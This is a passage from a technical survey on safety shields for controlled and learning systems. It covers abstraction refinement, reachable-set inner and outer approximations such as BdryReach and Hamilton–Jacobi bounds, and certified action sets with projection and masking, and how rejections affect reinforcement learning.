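In the 2015 competition, by contrast, Simple BDD Solver did better with refinement. Jacobs and colleagues gave each tool an hour of processor time for each of 250 problems, and Simple BDD Solver solved 195 with refinement and 185 without it. With refinement, it was the only single-threaded entry to solve nine of the problems, including some about scheduling washing tanks, controlling a hard disk and running an assembly line. AbsSynthe's refinement algorithm was not entered. AbsSynthe's best single-threaded entry, which instead split the specification into smaller games, solved 187.

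The two results come from different tools and different problems, so they do not contradict each other. But both comparisons make refinement look better than it is for building a shield, because they measure only the time to decide whether a controller exists. Computing the fixed point directly also produces the whole winning region, from which the permissive rule follows, whereas a refinement algorithm that stops early must still compute that region.

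### Random outcomes

In a Markov decision process, each action leads to several outcomes with known probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues treat such processes as games without a hostile environment. Their method merges states in which a player moves but leaves chance events as they are, which keeps the probabilities exact. The controller's goal is an average or discounted reward of at least p. Each cell receives the lowest reward of any state in it, which adds a second source of caution. The method can split cells for this reason too.

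One of their examples has 11 states, and the controller can secure an average reward of 0.7. In a coarse abstraction, the environment can hold that average to 0.15. If the designer had asked for only 0.1, the loop would have accepted this abstraction, and the designer would not have learned that 0.7 was possible.

Counterexamples also become more complicated. If the probability of failure must stay below 1%, a single failing path with a probability of 0.1% does not prove a violation, but many such paths together may. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) shows that neither sets of paths nor trees are enough for some properties, and uses small Markov decision processes as counterexamples instead. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, but a fast algorithm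 can find one from which nothing can be removed without losing the violation. The method verifies that a property holds whatever choices are made, so it checks finished systems and does not produce a shield.

### Refinement without an end

AbsSynthe's loop always terminates because each round makes one more latch visible, and once all of them are visible, the abstract game is the real one. Infinite games have no such limit on the number of rounds.

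Even without abstraction, the search may never finish. For example, suppose a number doubles at every step and must stay below 1. If it starts at 0, it stays there and is always safe. A backward search finds that numbers from 0.5 upwards lose within one step, those from 0.25 upwards within two, those from 0.125 upwards within three, and so on. It adds new losing states in every round, so it never confirms that 0 is safe. With an abstraction that puts 0 in its own cell, the search can confirm this immediately, because that cell leads only to itself.

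The abstraction itself can also prevent refinement from reaching an answer. For the oscillator with the disc-shaped obstacle, no finite number of square cells proves safety, so a loop that cuts squares into smaller squares would never end. False edges from loose successor bounds have the same effect. For the earlier vehicle with x⁺ = x − 0.4x, interval arithmetic computes successors down to −0.4w for the lowest cell, [0, w). This range includes negative numbers however small w becomes, so no split removes the false edge. Rewriting the formula as x⁺ = 0.6x removes it without splitting. A refinement program for continuous systems should therefore try a tighter set computation before it adds cells.

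Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games*, note that solving these games is undecidable in general, even if one player never has a choice. They test solvers on a well-known game with five buckets in a circle. In each round, a stepmother distributes one litre of water among the buckets, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring ones. The stepmother wins if a bucket overflows, and she can always force this if each bucket holds less than 2 litres. In shielding terms, the stepmother is the environment, and when she can force an overflow, no shield can protect Cinderella.

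The table compares the paper's method with two fixed-point solvers, GenSys and rpgsolve. Times are in seconds, with a limit of five minutes.

| Capacity (litres) | GenSys | rpgsolve | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 − 10⁻¹⁰ | timeout | timeout | 0.4 |

The length of the game probably explains the timeouts. The stepmother can keep two non-adjacent buckets equally full, and Cinderella can empty only one of them each round. The other then holds 1/2 litre after the first round, 3/4 after the second, 7/8 after the third, and so on. Once it holds more than the capacity minus 1 litre, another litre makes it overflow. Reaching that level takes four rounds for a capacity of 1.9 litres but 34 for 2 − 10⁻¹⁰, and a fixed-point solver has to work back through them.

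The new method avoids this by searching for a ranking certificate, a function that gives each state a number, which must be at least 0 at the start. Until the target is reached, every move by Cinderella must lower the number by at least 1 without making it negative, and the stepmother must always have a move that does the same. The number cannot fall forever, so the play reaches the target and the stepmother wins. The method only looks for polynomial certificates and strategies up to a chosen degree, so if it finds none, a shield may still exist.

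### Explaining why no shield exists

A genuine environment strategy is useful to a designer, but a complete one may be too complicated to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest sequence of environment moves that defeats every possible shield.

Rodríguez and colleagues give an example in which the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the shield responds with an integer y. If x is below 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the second y must be an integer greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible. They call these two moves an unconditional explanation because the moves defeat the shield whatever it does.

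To find it, their program writes out the requirements for k steps and asks a solver whether

there are x₀, …, x₍k−1₎ such that for all y₀, …, y₍k−1₎ some requirement fails.

The program starts with k = 1 and increases k until the answer is yes or k reaches a limit. Some contradictory specifications have no unconditional explanation, because the environment's choices must depend on what the shield has already done. For these, the program lets each x depend on the earlier values of y. Every safety specification that no shield can satisfy has a conditional explanation of this kind at some finite length.

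Conditional explanations can be shorter than unconditional ones but are harder to follow. Another example has an unconditional explanation with four steps and a conditional one with two. In the conditional explanation, the environment first plays 7. The rules then require the next y to be at least 10 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise. In the first case the environment plays 10, which requires y to be below 10, and in the second it plays 18, which requires y to be above 18.

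Rodríguez and colleagues can also translate the numerical requirements into true-or-false variables before the search. Unlike a grid, this translation preserves exactly what each player can achieve, so coarse cells never cause a failure. A designer who receives an explanation of a failure has to change the requirements or the assumptions about the environment, because no refinement will produce a shield.

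## Bounding the true reachable set from both sides

When a safety check is undecided, either the danger is real or the computation is too imprecise. An inner approximation can help distinguish the two, because any unsafe state it contains is a real danger under the model. If only the over-approximation contains an unsafe state, the check remains undecided, but a more precise computation will usually settle it. The three-valued safety games in the previous section apply the same pair of bounds to cells.

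Suppose a drone in a corridor can be anywhere between 3.5 m and 11 m from its starting point after two seconds. The program is not given this interval, so it computes the over-approximation [3, 12] and the inner approximation [4, 10.5], and later repeats the calculation with finer settings. The table shows the verdicts for four positions of a wall that closes off the corridor.

| Wall at | Bounds [3, 12] and [4, 10.5] | Bounds [3.4, 11.1] and [3.6, 10.9] |
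|---|---|---|
| 13 m | Safe | Safe |
| 11.5 m | Undecided | Safe |
| 10.8 m | Undecided | Unsafe |
| 10 m | Unsafe | Unsafe |

With the first pair of bounds, a shield would refuse the flight in the last three cases, but only the refusal at 11.5 m is false. An engineer can rerun checks like these offline to find which refusals came from imprecision.

### The Hausdorff distance

The two bounds also limit how large the excess can be. The Hausdorff distance between two sets A and B is

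d(A, B) = max{ sup over a in A of dist(a, B), sup over b in B of dist(b, A) },

where dist(a, B) is the distance from the point a to the nearest part of B. In words, it is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. For two intervals, it is the larger of the differences between their left ends and between their right ends. The first pair of bounds for the drone differs by 1 m on the left and 1.5 m on the right, so the distance is 1.5 m.

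Every point of the over-approximation lies within 1.5 m of the inner approximation, which the true set contains, so the over-approximation extends at most 1.5 m beyond the true set. The check can therefore reject a safe flight only if the wall is within 1.5 m of the true set. In the example, the actual excess is 1 m.

In a state space with both positions and velocities, the distance depends on the units. An error of 1 m counts the same as an error of 1 m/s, although one may matter far more for a collision.

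### Reachable for whom?

When a controller and a disturbance both act on the system, "reachable" can have several meanings. Suppose a robot at position x moves to x + u + w, where the controller chooses u between −2 and 2 and the wind w is between −1 and 1.

| Set | Example | What an inner approximation proves |
|---|---|---|
| End positions reachable from 0 for some control and some wind | [−3, 3] | A position can occur |
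| End positions the controller can reach from 0 whatever the wind, if it measures the wind first | [−1, 1] | A goal is attainable |
| Starting positions from which the controller can end in [−1.5, 1.5] whatever the wind, without measuring it | [−2.5, 2.5] | A safe continuation exists |

An unsafe position in [−3, 3] proves that the robot is in danger if the controller or fallback manoeuvre is already fixed, so that only the starting state and the wind can vary. Otherwise it isn't proof, because the controller might avoid that position by choosing a different u.

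The interval [−1, 1] is what the controller can achieve by compensating for the wind. Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, write such sets with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every w there is a u". If the controller has to choose u before it knows the wind, the condition becomes "there is one u that works for every w", and the set is empty because any wind shifts the robot away from the chosen point. They note that this requirement is usually too strict and relax it by allowing a tolerance in time or position. With a position tolerance of 1 m, the robot can guarantee getting close enough to any point in [−2, 2].

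Shields depend on sets of starting positions like the one in the last row. If a program treated the wind as helpful, it would compute [−4.5, 4.5] instead of [−2.5, 2.5]. A shield would then allow the robot to be at 4, where a wind of +1 would move it to 3 even with the best control. *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties* (Xue, Fränzle and Zhan, 2018) makes the same distinction. Its set contains only states from which the system reaches the target under every disturbance without leaving the permitted region. The model has no separate control input, so the method suits a controller that is already fixed.

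### Following the boundary of the starting set

If a system has no inputs or disturbances and its dynamics are smooth enough, two trajectories never meet. States on the boundary of the starting set then end on the boundary of the reachable set, and states inside the starting set end inside the reachable set. A program can use this to find an inner approximation.

Suppose a step doubles every state, so the starting interval [1, 2] leads to [2, 4]. The program computes the over-approximation [1.8, 4.3] for the whole interval, and [1.95, 2.05] and [3.9, 4.1] for its two ends. Any interval that avoids both end ranges contains no boundary point of the true set, so it lies entirely inside or outside that set. The program proposes [2.06, 3.89] and traces its midpoint back to about 1.49, which is in the starting interval, so the whole proposed interval is reachable. The interval [4.15, 4.3] also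 avoids both end ranges, but the program would reject it because its midpoint traces back to 2.11, outside the starting interval.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*, extend this to many dimensions with zonotopes. The faces of a zonotope are themselves zonotopes, so existing methods can propagate them. At each step their tool, BdryReach, does the following:

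1. It finds the faces of the current inner approximation and cuts them into smaller pieces.
2. It over-approximates where the whole set goes and where each piece of the boundary goes.
3. It shrinks the over-approximation of the whole set until it no longer touches any of the boundary's images.
4. It traces the centre of the result back in time and accepts the result if the computed range for the centre lies within the current set.

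The pieces in the first step do not overlap, unlike the halves of a zonotope cut along one generator. The program makes these pieces by sliding the faces on one side of the zonotope along a generator. Each face sweeps out one piece, and a zonotope with one generator fewer remains. This splits the earlier example, the interval [−2, 2] with two generators, into [−2, 0] and [0, 2].

The number of faces limits the method. In n dimensions, each choice of n − 1 generators can produce a pair of opposite faces, so a zonotope with 24 generators in 12 dimensions may have about 2.5 million pairs. The third step helps because it often removes generators.

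### Two ways to shrink the set

Kochdumper and Althoff's 2020 method also uses the boundary. According to Goubault and Putot, it scales down an over-approximation until a boundary test succeeds. It uses polynomial zonotopes, so its inner approximations can be curved, but Ren and colleagues point out that the starting set must be a box.

Shrinking a set by the same factor in every direction can lose a lot of it. Suppose the over-approximation is a box 20 m long and 2 m wide, and the images of the boundary reach 0.5 m inwards on every side. Scaling the box until it avoids those images halves both dimensions, to 10 m by 1 m. BdryReach adjusts each generator separately, which would give 19 m by 1 m. It first shortens the generators closest to perpendicular to the piece of boundary that the set has to avoid.

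The table compares BdryReach with CORA's implementation of the 2020 method. The width ratio is the width of the inner approximation divided by the width of a box around 1,000 simulated end states, measured on the worst axis.

| System | State variables | Time, BdryReach | Ratio, BdryReach | Time, CORA | Ratio, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical oscillator | 2 | 23.6 s | 0.88 | 36.5 s | 0.57 |
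| Rössler system | 3 | 27.7 s | 0.76 | 36.6 s | 0.78 |
| Lotka–Volterra system | 4 | 10.4 s | 0.65 | 335 s | 0.34 |
| Six water tanks | 6 | 50.8 s | 0.82 | 201 s | 0.63 |
| Biological system I | 7 | 1.7 s | 0.96 | 126 s | 0.90 |
| Biological system II | 9 | 72.5 s | 0.95 | 188 s | 0.88 |
| Twelve water tanks | 12 | 236 s | 0.77 | 1,835 s | 0.56 |

BdryReach was faster than CORA on all seven systems and tighter on six. Part of the speed difference may come from the programming language, since BdryReach uses C++ and CORA runs in MATLAB.

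The ratios probably make both methods look tighter than they are, because random simulations rarely reach the extremes. For example, if a state variable is the sum of 12 independent quantities between −1 and 1, it can range from −12 to 12, but 1,000 random samples typically reach only about ±6. An inner approximation that covered half the true range would then have a ratio of almost 1. Comparing widths also understates the missing volume. Shrinking every side of a 12-dimensional box to 77% of its length leaves only 4% of the volume.

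The inner sets also shrink over time, because each step starts from the previous inner approximation and loses a little more. For the twelve tanks, the ratio fell from 0.77 at time 60 to 0.49 at time 100, and for the first biological system it fell from 0.96 at time 0.2 to 0.41 at time 1.3. CORA's method found no inner approximation over the longer periods. This shrinking is the inward counterpart of the wrapping effect, and it makes real violations late in a long prediction harder to prove.

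### Bounds from slopes

The mean value theorem can also give inner bounds. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.1x² on [−1, 1] has f(0) = 0 and a slope between 0.8 and 1.2. The largest slope gives the over-approximation [−1.2, 1.2]. The smallest slope gives the inner approximation [−0.8, 0.8], because f rises by at least 0.8 from 0 to 1 and falls by at least 0.8 from 0 to −1. Since f is continuous, it takes every value in between. The true range is [−0.9, 1.1].

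With an added disturbance w between −0.3 and 0.3, the values reachable for some disturbance include [−1.1, 1.1], because x and w can push in the same direction. The values reachable whatever the disturbance are only guaranteed to include [−0.5, 0.5], because x has to use up to 0.3 of its effect to cancel w. Goubault and Putot extend this calculation to any sequence of "for all" and "there exists". Their method needs only outer bounds on the function's values and slopes, which ordinary reachability tools can supply. But if the slope for a variable might be zero, that variable adds nothing to the inner bound.

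Inner bounds are harder to compute when a function has several outputs. As x ranges from −1 to 1, each coordinate of the function (x, x) takes every value in that range, but the function reaches only the diagonal of the square. Combining separate inner bounds for the two coordinates would wrongly include points such as (1, −1). Goubault and Putot therefore solve a slightly relaxed problem for each coordinate, and the answers together give a region that the function is guaranteed to cover.

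They also tried exact quantifier elimination, an algebraic method, on a vehicle with three state variables moving for half a second. The full problem timed out in Mathematica. Computing the outer bound separately for each coordinate took about 25, 12 and 0.05 s. The separate answers could not be combined into an inner bound because they might need different controls. The method also assumes that controls and disturbances are constant over short intervals.

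### Polynomials above and below a value function

Jones and Peet (2019), in *Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds*, describe reachable sets with a value function instead of moving sets forward through time. The target is the set where a polynomial g is at most 1, and the value function V*(x, t) is the smallest value of g that the system can attain at the final time T from state x at time t. The states that can reach the target are those with V*(x, 0) ≤ 1. To obtain a forward reachable set, they reverse the dynamics and use the starting set as the target.

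The exact value function is hard to compute, so they look for polynomials on either side of it. A polynomial V that satisfies

∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, u) ≥ 0 for all x, u and t, and V(x, T) ≤ g(x)

never falls along a trajectory. Its value at the start is therefore no larger than g at the end, so it lies below V*. The set where it is at most 1 contains the reachable set. Reversing both inequalities gives a polynomial above V* and an inner approximation.

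A solver searches for both polynomials at once and minimizes the total gap between them over a chosen region. It proves the inequalities by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. The dynamics must be polynomial, and the search becomes large with many state variables. A degree-4 polynomial in time and two state variables has up to 35 coefficients, but with 12 state variables it has up to 2,380.

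Jones and Peet tested reachable sets on two systems with two state variables each. They used degree 4 for the Van der Pol oscillator over a period of 1, and degrees 3 and 4 for a rotation over a period of 5. They call the Hausdorff distance between the bounds negligible, but they support this with plots and give no measured distances.

With a free input, the inner bound can stay loose however high the polynomial's degree. The upper polynomial has to satisfy its inequality for every u, so it guarantees that the system reaches the target whatever the input, whereas V* is the value under the best input. One of the paper's examples is dx/dt = xu, with u between −1 and 1 and g(x) = x. From x = 1, the best input lowers x to 0.37 after one unit of time, and the worst raises it to 2.72. The upper polynomial must therefore be at least 2.72 at x = 1, while V* is 0.37.

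If the input is a disturbance, a safety guarantee must cover the worst case. Xue and colleagues use polynomial upper bounds to build inner approximations that account for the worst case and also enforce constraints on the state along the way. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the volume that a sequence of these approximations misses inside the true set can shrink to zero.

### Proving or disproving safety automatically

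For linear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues combine both bounds in a loop that needs no manual tuning. The program calculates an upper bound on each source of error and sets the time step and number of generators so that the over-approximation stays within a chosen Hausdorff distance ε of the true set.

The program can provably meet any positive ε in finite time. As with the braking car, halving the time step roughly halves the accumulated error if the method is wrapping-free. In a test on an electrical circuit with two state variables, reducing ε from 0.04 to 0.01 increased the running time from 0.26 s to 0.55 s.

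Once ε is known, the program gets an inner approximation by keeping only the points whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely in the over-approximation. If the over-approximation is [3, 12] and ε is 1, the inner approximation is [4, 11].

This works because the reachable set of a linear system at any time is convex if the starting and input sets are. It can fail when the reachable set is not convex. Suppose a hybrid system can reach [0, 4] and [5, 9] but nothing between them. Every point in the interval [0, 9] is within 0.5 of this set, but removing 0.5 from each end leaves [0.5, 8.5], which still contains the unreachable point 4.5. A known error bound alone is therefore not enough for most nonlinear systems.

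When a system has many state variables, the program replaces the ball with a simpler shape that has only 2n corners for n variables. To keep the inner approximation within the chosen distance of the true set, it must then make the over-approximation √n times more precise, or about 32 times for 1,000 variables.

The loop uses simulations to estimate an initial ε, computes both sets, and compares them with the specification. If neither set shows whether the system meets the specification, the loop uses the distances or overlaps between the sets to choose a new ε, between 10% and 90% of the old one, and repeats the process.

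Wetzlinger and colleagues tested the loop on ten ARCH competition problems with 48 to 1,000 state variables. It reached the correct answer on all ten in one to four rounds. The table shows five of them.

| Problem | State variables | Verdict | Rounds | Automated loop | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital building | 48 | Safe | 1 | 2.1 s | 3.3 s | 0.012 s |
| Vibrating beam | 200 | Safe | 2 | 144 s | 30 s | 12 s |
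| Space station, looser limit | 270 | Safe | 2 | 75 s | 59 s | 10 s |
| Space station, stricter limit | 270 | Unsafe | 3 | 191 s | 38 s | 10 s |
| Heat flow | 1,000 | Safe | 1 | 59 s | 9.3 s | 32 s |

The other tools' times come from the competition, where experts had tuned the settings, and exclude the time spent tuning. For the unsafe problem, those tools only had to report that they could not prove safety.

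The loop also proved that a car could follow a planned path safely among six other vehicles, despite disturbances and measurement errors. The specification contained 460 polytopes for the road boundary and 170 for the other vehicles at different times. The proof took 64 s, which is fast enough for testing a planner but much too slow for a shield.

### When the loop cannot finish

The proof of termination shows that each computation of a reachable set finishes, but not that the number of rounds is finite. If some state variables have no uncertainty, the true set is flat, like a line in a plane. No ball fits inside a flat set, so the inner approximation is empty in every round. The loop can still prove such a system safe, as it did for the car, whose planned path has no uncertainty. But if the system is unsafe, the loop refines forever. Wetzlinger and colleagues note that these cases are easy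 to detect and recommend searching for an unsafe trajectory by simulation instead.

The loop also never finishes if the true set touches the unsafe region without entering it. If the true set is [0, 10] and the unsafe region starts at 10, every slightly enlarged set overlaps the region and every slightly reduced one misses it. An exact touch is unlikely in practice, but a near miss takes a long time to check. If the true clearance is 1 mm, the program may have to reduce the error below 1 mm before it can prove safety.

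### Simulation as a lower bound

Every simulated state is reachable, apart from numerical error, so simulations also bound the true reachable set from inside. They take little compute, work for almost any model, and can prove a violation with a single unsafe run. When a safety check is undecided, it therefore makes sense to run simulations before computing an inner approximation.

An over-approximation can help choose which starting states to simulate from. Kochdumper and colleagues use the factors of a polynomial zonotope to find which starting states correspond to a given part of the computed set. If that part overlaps the unsafe region, a program can simulate from those states instead of from random ones. They report that this finds violations significantly faster. The selected states are only candidates, since the system may be unable to reach any state in that part of the computed set.

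Simulations do not show which states between the simulated ones are reachable. Straight lines between simulated points contain only reachable states if the true set is convex, as it is for many linear systems at a fixed time. Otherwise, the lines can pass through unreachable states, as they would for the parabola in the earlier example.

A single point can prove a violation, but a shield's stored safe set has to be a region, because the system will almost never be in exactly one of the simulated states. Even a million safe starting points do not show that the states between them are safe.

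## From reachable sets to permitted actions

A shield has to decide which actions are safe, so it must turn sets of states into a set of actions. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the safe action set in state x as

A_s(x) = {u ∈ A : R(x, u) ⊆ S}.

A is again the set of all actions, R(x, u) contains every state that can follow x under action u, and S is a set of safe states that the controller can keep the system in. Over-approximating R(x, u) or using an inner approximation of S leaves a smaller set of verified, or certified, actions, A_φ(x).

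### How excess in the state costs actions

Suppose a robot's position x must not exceed 1. It moves according to x⁺ = x + u + w, where the agent chooses u between −0.5 and 0.5 and the disturbance w lies between −0.1 and 0.1. From x = 0.5 the next position is at most 0.6 + u, so every u up to 0.4 is safe. If the program's enclosure overestimates this upper bound by 0.15, the bound becomes 0.75 + u, and the check certifies only actions up to 0.25. The action u = 0.35 would move the robot to a position between 0.75 and 0.95, but the check computes positions up to 1.1 and rejects it.

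The excess matters only near the limit. At positions up to 0.25, the check still certifies every action.

Over-approximation restricts actions more when they have little effect on the state. An acceleration held for 0.1 s changes a vehicle's position by only 0.005 m for each m/s², so an excess of 1 cm in the computed position removes 2 m/s² of permitted acceleration. In general, an excess of e removes e/g from the range of permitted actions, where g is the distance that one unit of action moves the state.

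The loss also grows with the number of action dimensions. If the robot must also stay above 0, the safe actions at x = 0.5 run from −0.4 to 0.4, and the check certifies only those from −0.25 to 0.25, or 62.5% of the safe range. With the same limits in three independent directions, it certifies 24% of the safe actions, and in six directions it certifies 6%.

### Masking, replacement and projection

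*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to keep an agent within the set of certified actions. Masking lets the agent choose only from that set. Replacement swaps a rejected action for another safe one, such as a fallback planner's action or a random sample from the set. Projection swaps a rejected action for the nearest certified one.

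When the robot proposes 0.35, projection reduces the action to 0.25, a change of 0.1. Replacing it with a standstill (u = 0) changes the action by 0.35, and replacing it with full retreat (u = −0.5) changes it by 0.85. How much the same false rejection changes the robot's action therefore depends on which replacement the shield uses.

Masking is easy with a short list of actions but harder with a continuous range, because the program needs an explicit description of the certified set. The ray mask, a continuous version, moves every action towards the centre of that set in proportion. Here the centre is −0.125, and a proposal of 0.35 becomes 0.16. Even 0.2, which the check certifies, becomes 0.07. With the exact safe set, they would become 0.28 and 0.15. Under a ray mask, an over-approximation therefore also changes actions that the check doesn't reject.

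### One reachability run for all actions

Checking one proposed action requires one reachable set, but projection also requires knowing which other actions are safe. Kochdumper and colleagues avoid a separate analysis for each action by treating the action as an extra state variable that stays constant during the prediction. The analysis starts from the current state combined with the whole set of actions.

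The action then enters the polynomial zonotope as a factor. For the robot, u = 0.5α with α between −1 and 1, and the computed next position is

0.5 + 0.5α + 0.1β₁ + 0.15β₂.

The factor β₁ stands for the disturbance and β₂ for the computational error. If all the factors vary, the set is [−0.25, 1.25], which covers every action. Setting α to 0.7 gives the set for u = 0.35, which is [0.6, 1.1], without rerunning the analysis. The shield can set α but not the β factors, so it must use their worst-case values. The condition 0.5 + 0.5α + 0.25 ≤ 1 then gives α ≤ 0.5, or u ≤ 0.25.

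With nonlinear dynamics, the formula also contains powers and products of the α factors.

Analysing all actions in one run gives a looser error bound, because the bound must hold for every action. Suppose the robot's error bound of 0.15 comes from a linear approximation in which the program bounds the second derivative with respect to u by 1.2. The actions have a half-width of 0.5, so the remainder is ½ × 1.2 × 0.5² = 0.15. If the program splits the actions at 0 and analyses each half separately, the remainder falls to 0.0375 and the limit on u rises to 0.3625. The proposed action of 0.35 then passes, but the program needs two runs instead of one.

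### Finding the nearest certified action

This method represents each obstacle as a polytope, the set of points that satisfy several linear inequalities Aₗx ≤ bₗ. A state is outside the polytope if it violates at least one of them. Substituting the polynomial zonotope for x turns each violation condition into a polynomial inequality in α, with a margin for the β factors. The program looks for the values of α closest to the agent's proposal that satisfy one of these polynomial inequalities for every obstacle and time interval where the computed set touches the obstacle.

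A yes-or-no variable for each inequality records which side of the obstacle the program relies on. This makes the search a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which is NP-hard in general.

A small excess in the reachable set can have a large effect when a robot must choose one side of an obstacle. Suppose a second robot will occupy positions 0.5 to 0.55 at the next step, so the first must end up on one side of it.

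| Computed sets | Certified actions | Action for a proposal of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.5 to −0.1, and 0.15 to 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.15 too wide at each end | −0.5 to −0.25 | −0.25 |

The excess closes the gap between the second robot and the limit at 1, so the shield sends the first robot backwards. This changes the action by 0.6, four times the error in the state.

Kochdumper and colleagues also describe shortcuts that save time but reject some safe actions. One replaces the polynomial zonotope with an ordinary zonotope, which makes all the inequalities linear. For example, the condition 0.5α + 0.2α² ≤ 0.4 permits α up to about 0.64. The ordinary zonotope replaces α² with an independent quantity between 0 and 1, so it permits α only up to 0.4.

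Another shortcut merges similar inequalities from neighbouring time intervals. Merging 1.1α₁ + 0.7α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3 with 1.3α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3 lowers the limit on α₁ from 0.23 to 0.08 when α₂ is 0.

Their shield can also miss safe actions because it fixes the form of the plan in advance. If the input must stay constant for the whole prediction, the plan can't include a swerve followed by a correction. Dividing the period into even two segments lets the system reach many more places. The paper argues that finer computation and more segments can make all of these losses arbitrarily small.

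### Tests on cars and quadrotors

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the shield on a physical model racecar and on three simulated systems. The times below are averages for finding the certified action and exclude the reachability analysis, most of which the program completed beforehand.

| System | State variables | Prediction | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model racecar | 5 | 2 s | 0.14 s | Reached the goal; crashed without the shield |
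| Car in 2,000 traffic scenes | 4 | 0.8 s | 0.043 s | No collisions; 10 without the shield |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 0.004 s | Stayed within the safe region |
| Quadrotor in 100 tunnels | 10 | 3 s | – | Smaller corrections than an earlier shield |

The planar quadrotor was fast because its safe region is convex, so the problem needed no yes-or-no variables.

In the traffic scenes, the car reached its goal 1,925 times with the shield and 1,907 times without it. Merging similar inequalities reduced the time to 0.035 s, and the car reached its goal one time fewer. False rejections evidently did little harm here, but the agent collided in only 0.5% of the scenes without the shield, so it may seldom have come close to the limits of the certified set.

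The tunnels were harder, and both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps (88%). The new shield changed the agent's chosen speed by 1.13 m/s on average, compared with 1.22 m/s for the earlier one. Since both intervened equally often, the new shield's smaller corrections may come from its search method. It calculates the nearest safe action, while the earlier shield searches by random sampling. The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected actions were safe.

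### Approximating the action set from inside

Even when the reachable sets are exact, the set of safe actions can have a shape that is hard to compute with. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) notes that designers commonly replace this set with a convex inner approximation, which is easier to compute with and always has a unique point nearest to any proposed action. Like a stored set of safe states, the approximation must not include anything unsafe, so it may leave out some safe actions.

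Suppose a car may accelerate in any direction up to a fixed limit, so its safe actions form a disc. The largest square inside the disc covers 64% of it. A regular octagon, which is a zonotope with four generators, covers 90%. Boxes cover a smaller share in higher dimensions, and the largest cube inside a ball covers 37% of its volume. The tunnel quadrotor's permitted speeds form such a ball, and Kochdumper and colleagues fitted a zonotope inside it.

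A zonotope is symmetric about its center, so it is a poor fit for a set that is not. For example, if two motors share a power supply, their possible outputs might be all pairs of nonnegative values that add up to at most 1, which form a triangle. The largest box inside this triangle covers half its area, and no zonotope inside it can cover more than two thirds. Walter and colleagues point out that the zonotope's symmetry can restrict the certified set unnecessarily near the limits of what the system can do.

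A convex approximation also has to exclude the safe actions on one side of an obstacle. For the two robots, the exact safe set has two parts, −0.5 to −0.1 and 0.15 to 0.4. A program that keeps only the larger part rejects the safe action 0.35 even though its reachable sets are exact.

The last comparison can also reject safe actions. Walter and colleagues test whether a zonotope of next states lies inside a zonotope of safe states. No known algorithm does this quickly in every case, so they use a faster condition that guarantees containment when it holds but may fail even when the first zonotope lies inside the second.

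### What a learner gets from a rejection

Rejections affect what an agent learns as well as what it does. Under projection, the robot carries out 0.25 for every proposal from 0.25 to 0.5, so all these proposals earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. An exact check would alias only the proposals from 0.4 to 0.5, so over-approximation raises the aliased share of all actions from 10% to 25%.

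Suppose the reward is highest at u = 0.1 and the agent proposes 0.3. With the exact check, the robot carries out 0.3, and the agent can discover that slightly smaller actions earn more. With the loose check, the robot carries out 0.25 whether the agent proposes 0.28, 0.3 or 0.32. Small changes to the proposal therefore have no effect, and learning can stall even though the loose check certifies the best action, 0.1.

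Many learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of each action, and adjust the agent in the direction that raises the estimate. If the shield counts as part of the environment, a perfect critic gives the same estimate for every action in the merged range. A real critic has errors, so its estimate may still slope there. The alternative is to treat projection as the last layer of the agent's network and differentiate through it. The derivative in the direction of the projection is then always zero.

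Markgraf and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same optimal value, and for one class of algorithms with random policies the training steps are also identical. With TD3, whose policy is deterministic, treating the shield as part of the environment did clearly better on three of four tasks, and several runs that took derivatives through the projection failed to converge.

The usual remedy is to restore a slope towards the certified set by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With such additions, differentiating through the projection matched or outperformed the other approach with penalties, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

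A penalty also applies when the check rejects a safe action. The robot's agent would be penalized for proposing 0.35 just as it would for a dangerous action, and would learn to avoid both. An engineer who later installed a more precise check might have to retrain the agent before it used the newly permitted actions. In the experiments, penalties considerably helped the A2C algorithm balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, where the best actions are usually well inside the safe set. They slightly reduced its return in a navigation task, where the best safe route runs close to obstacles.

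Walter and colleagues studied agents that learn from the derivatives of a simulator. The reward's derivative passes back through the simulated motion and then through the shield, so a shield with a zero derivative blocks it directly. The table gives the returns for SHAC, which learns this way. Higher returns are better, and the averages exclude runs that never converged.

| Task | No shield | Projection | Ray mask |
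|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Quadrotor | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Household energy | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |

The pendulum has only one action dimension, so projection can remove the whole learning signal. Two of ten runs with projection got stuck, compared with one without a shield and none with the ray mask. Adding a penalty made projection perform about as well as unshielded training. Walter and colleagues suspect that noise disrupted the derivatives in the energy task and that the shields helped by damping them.

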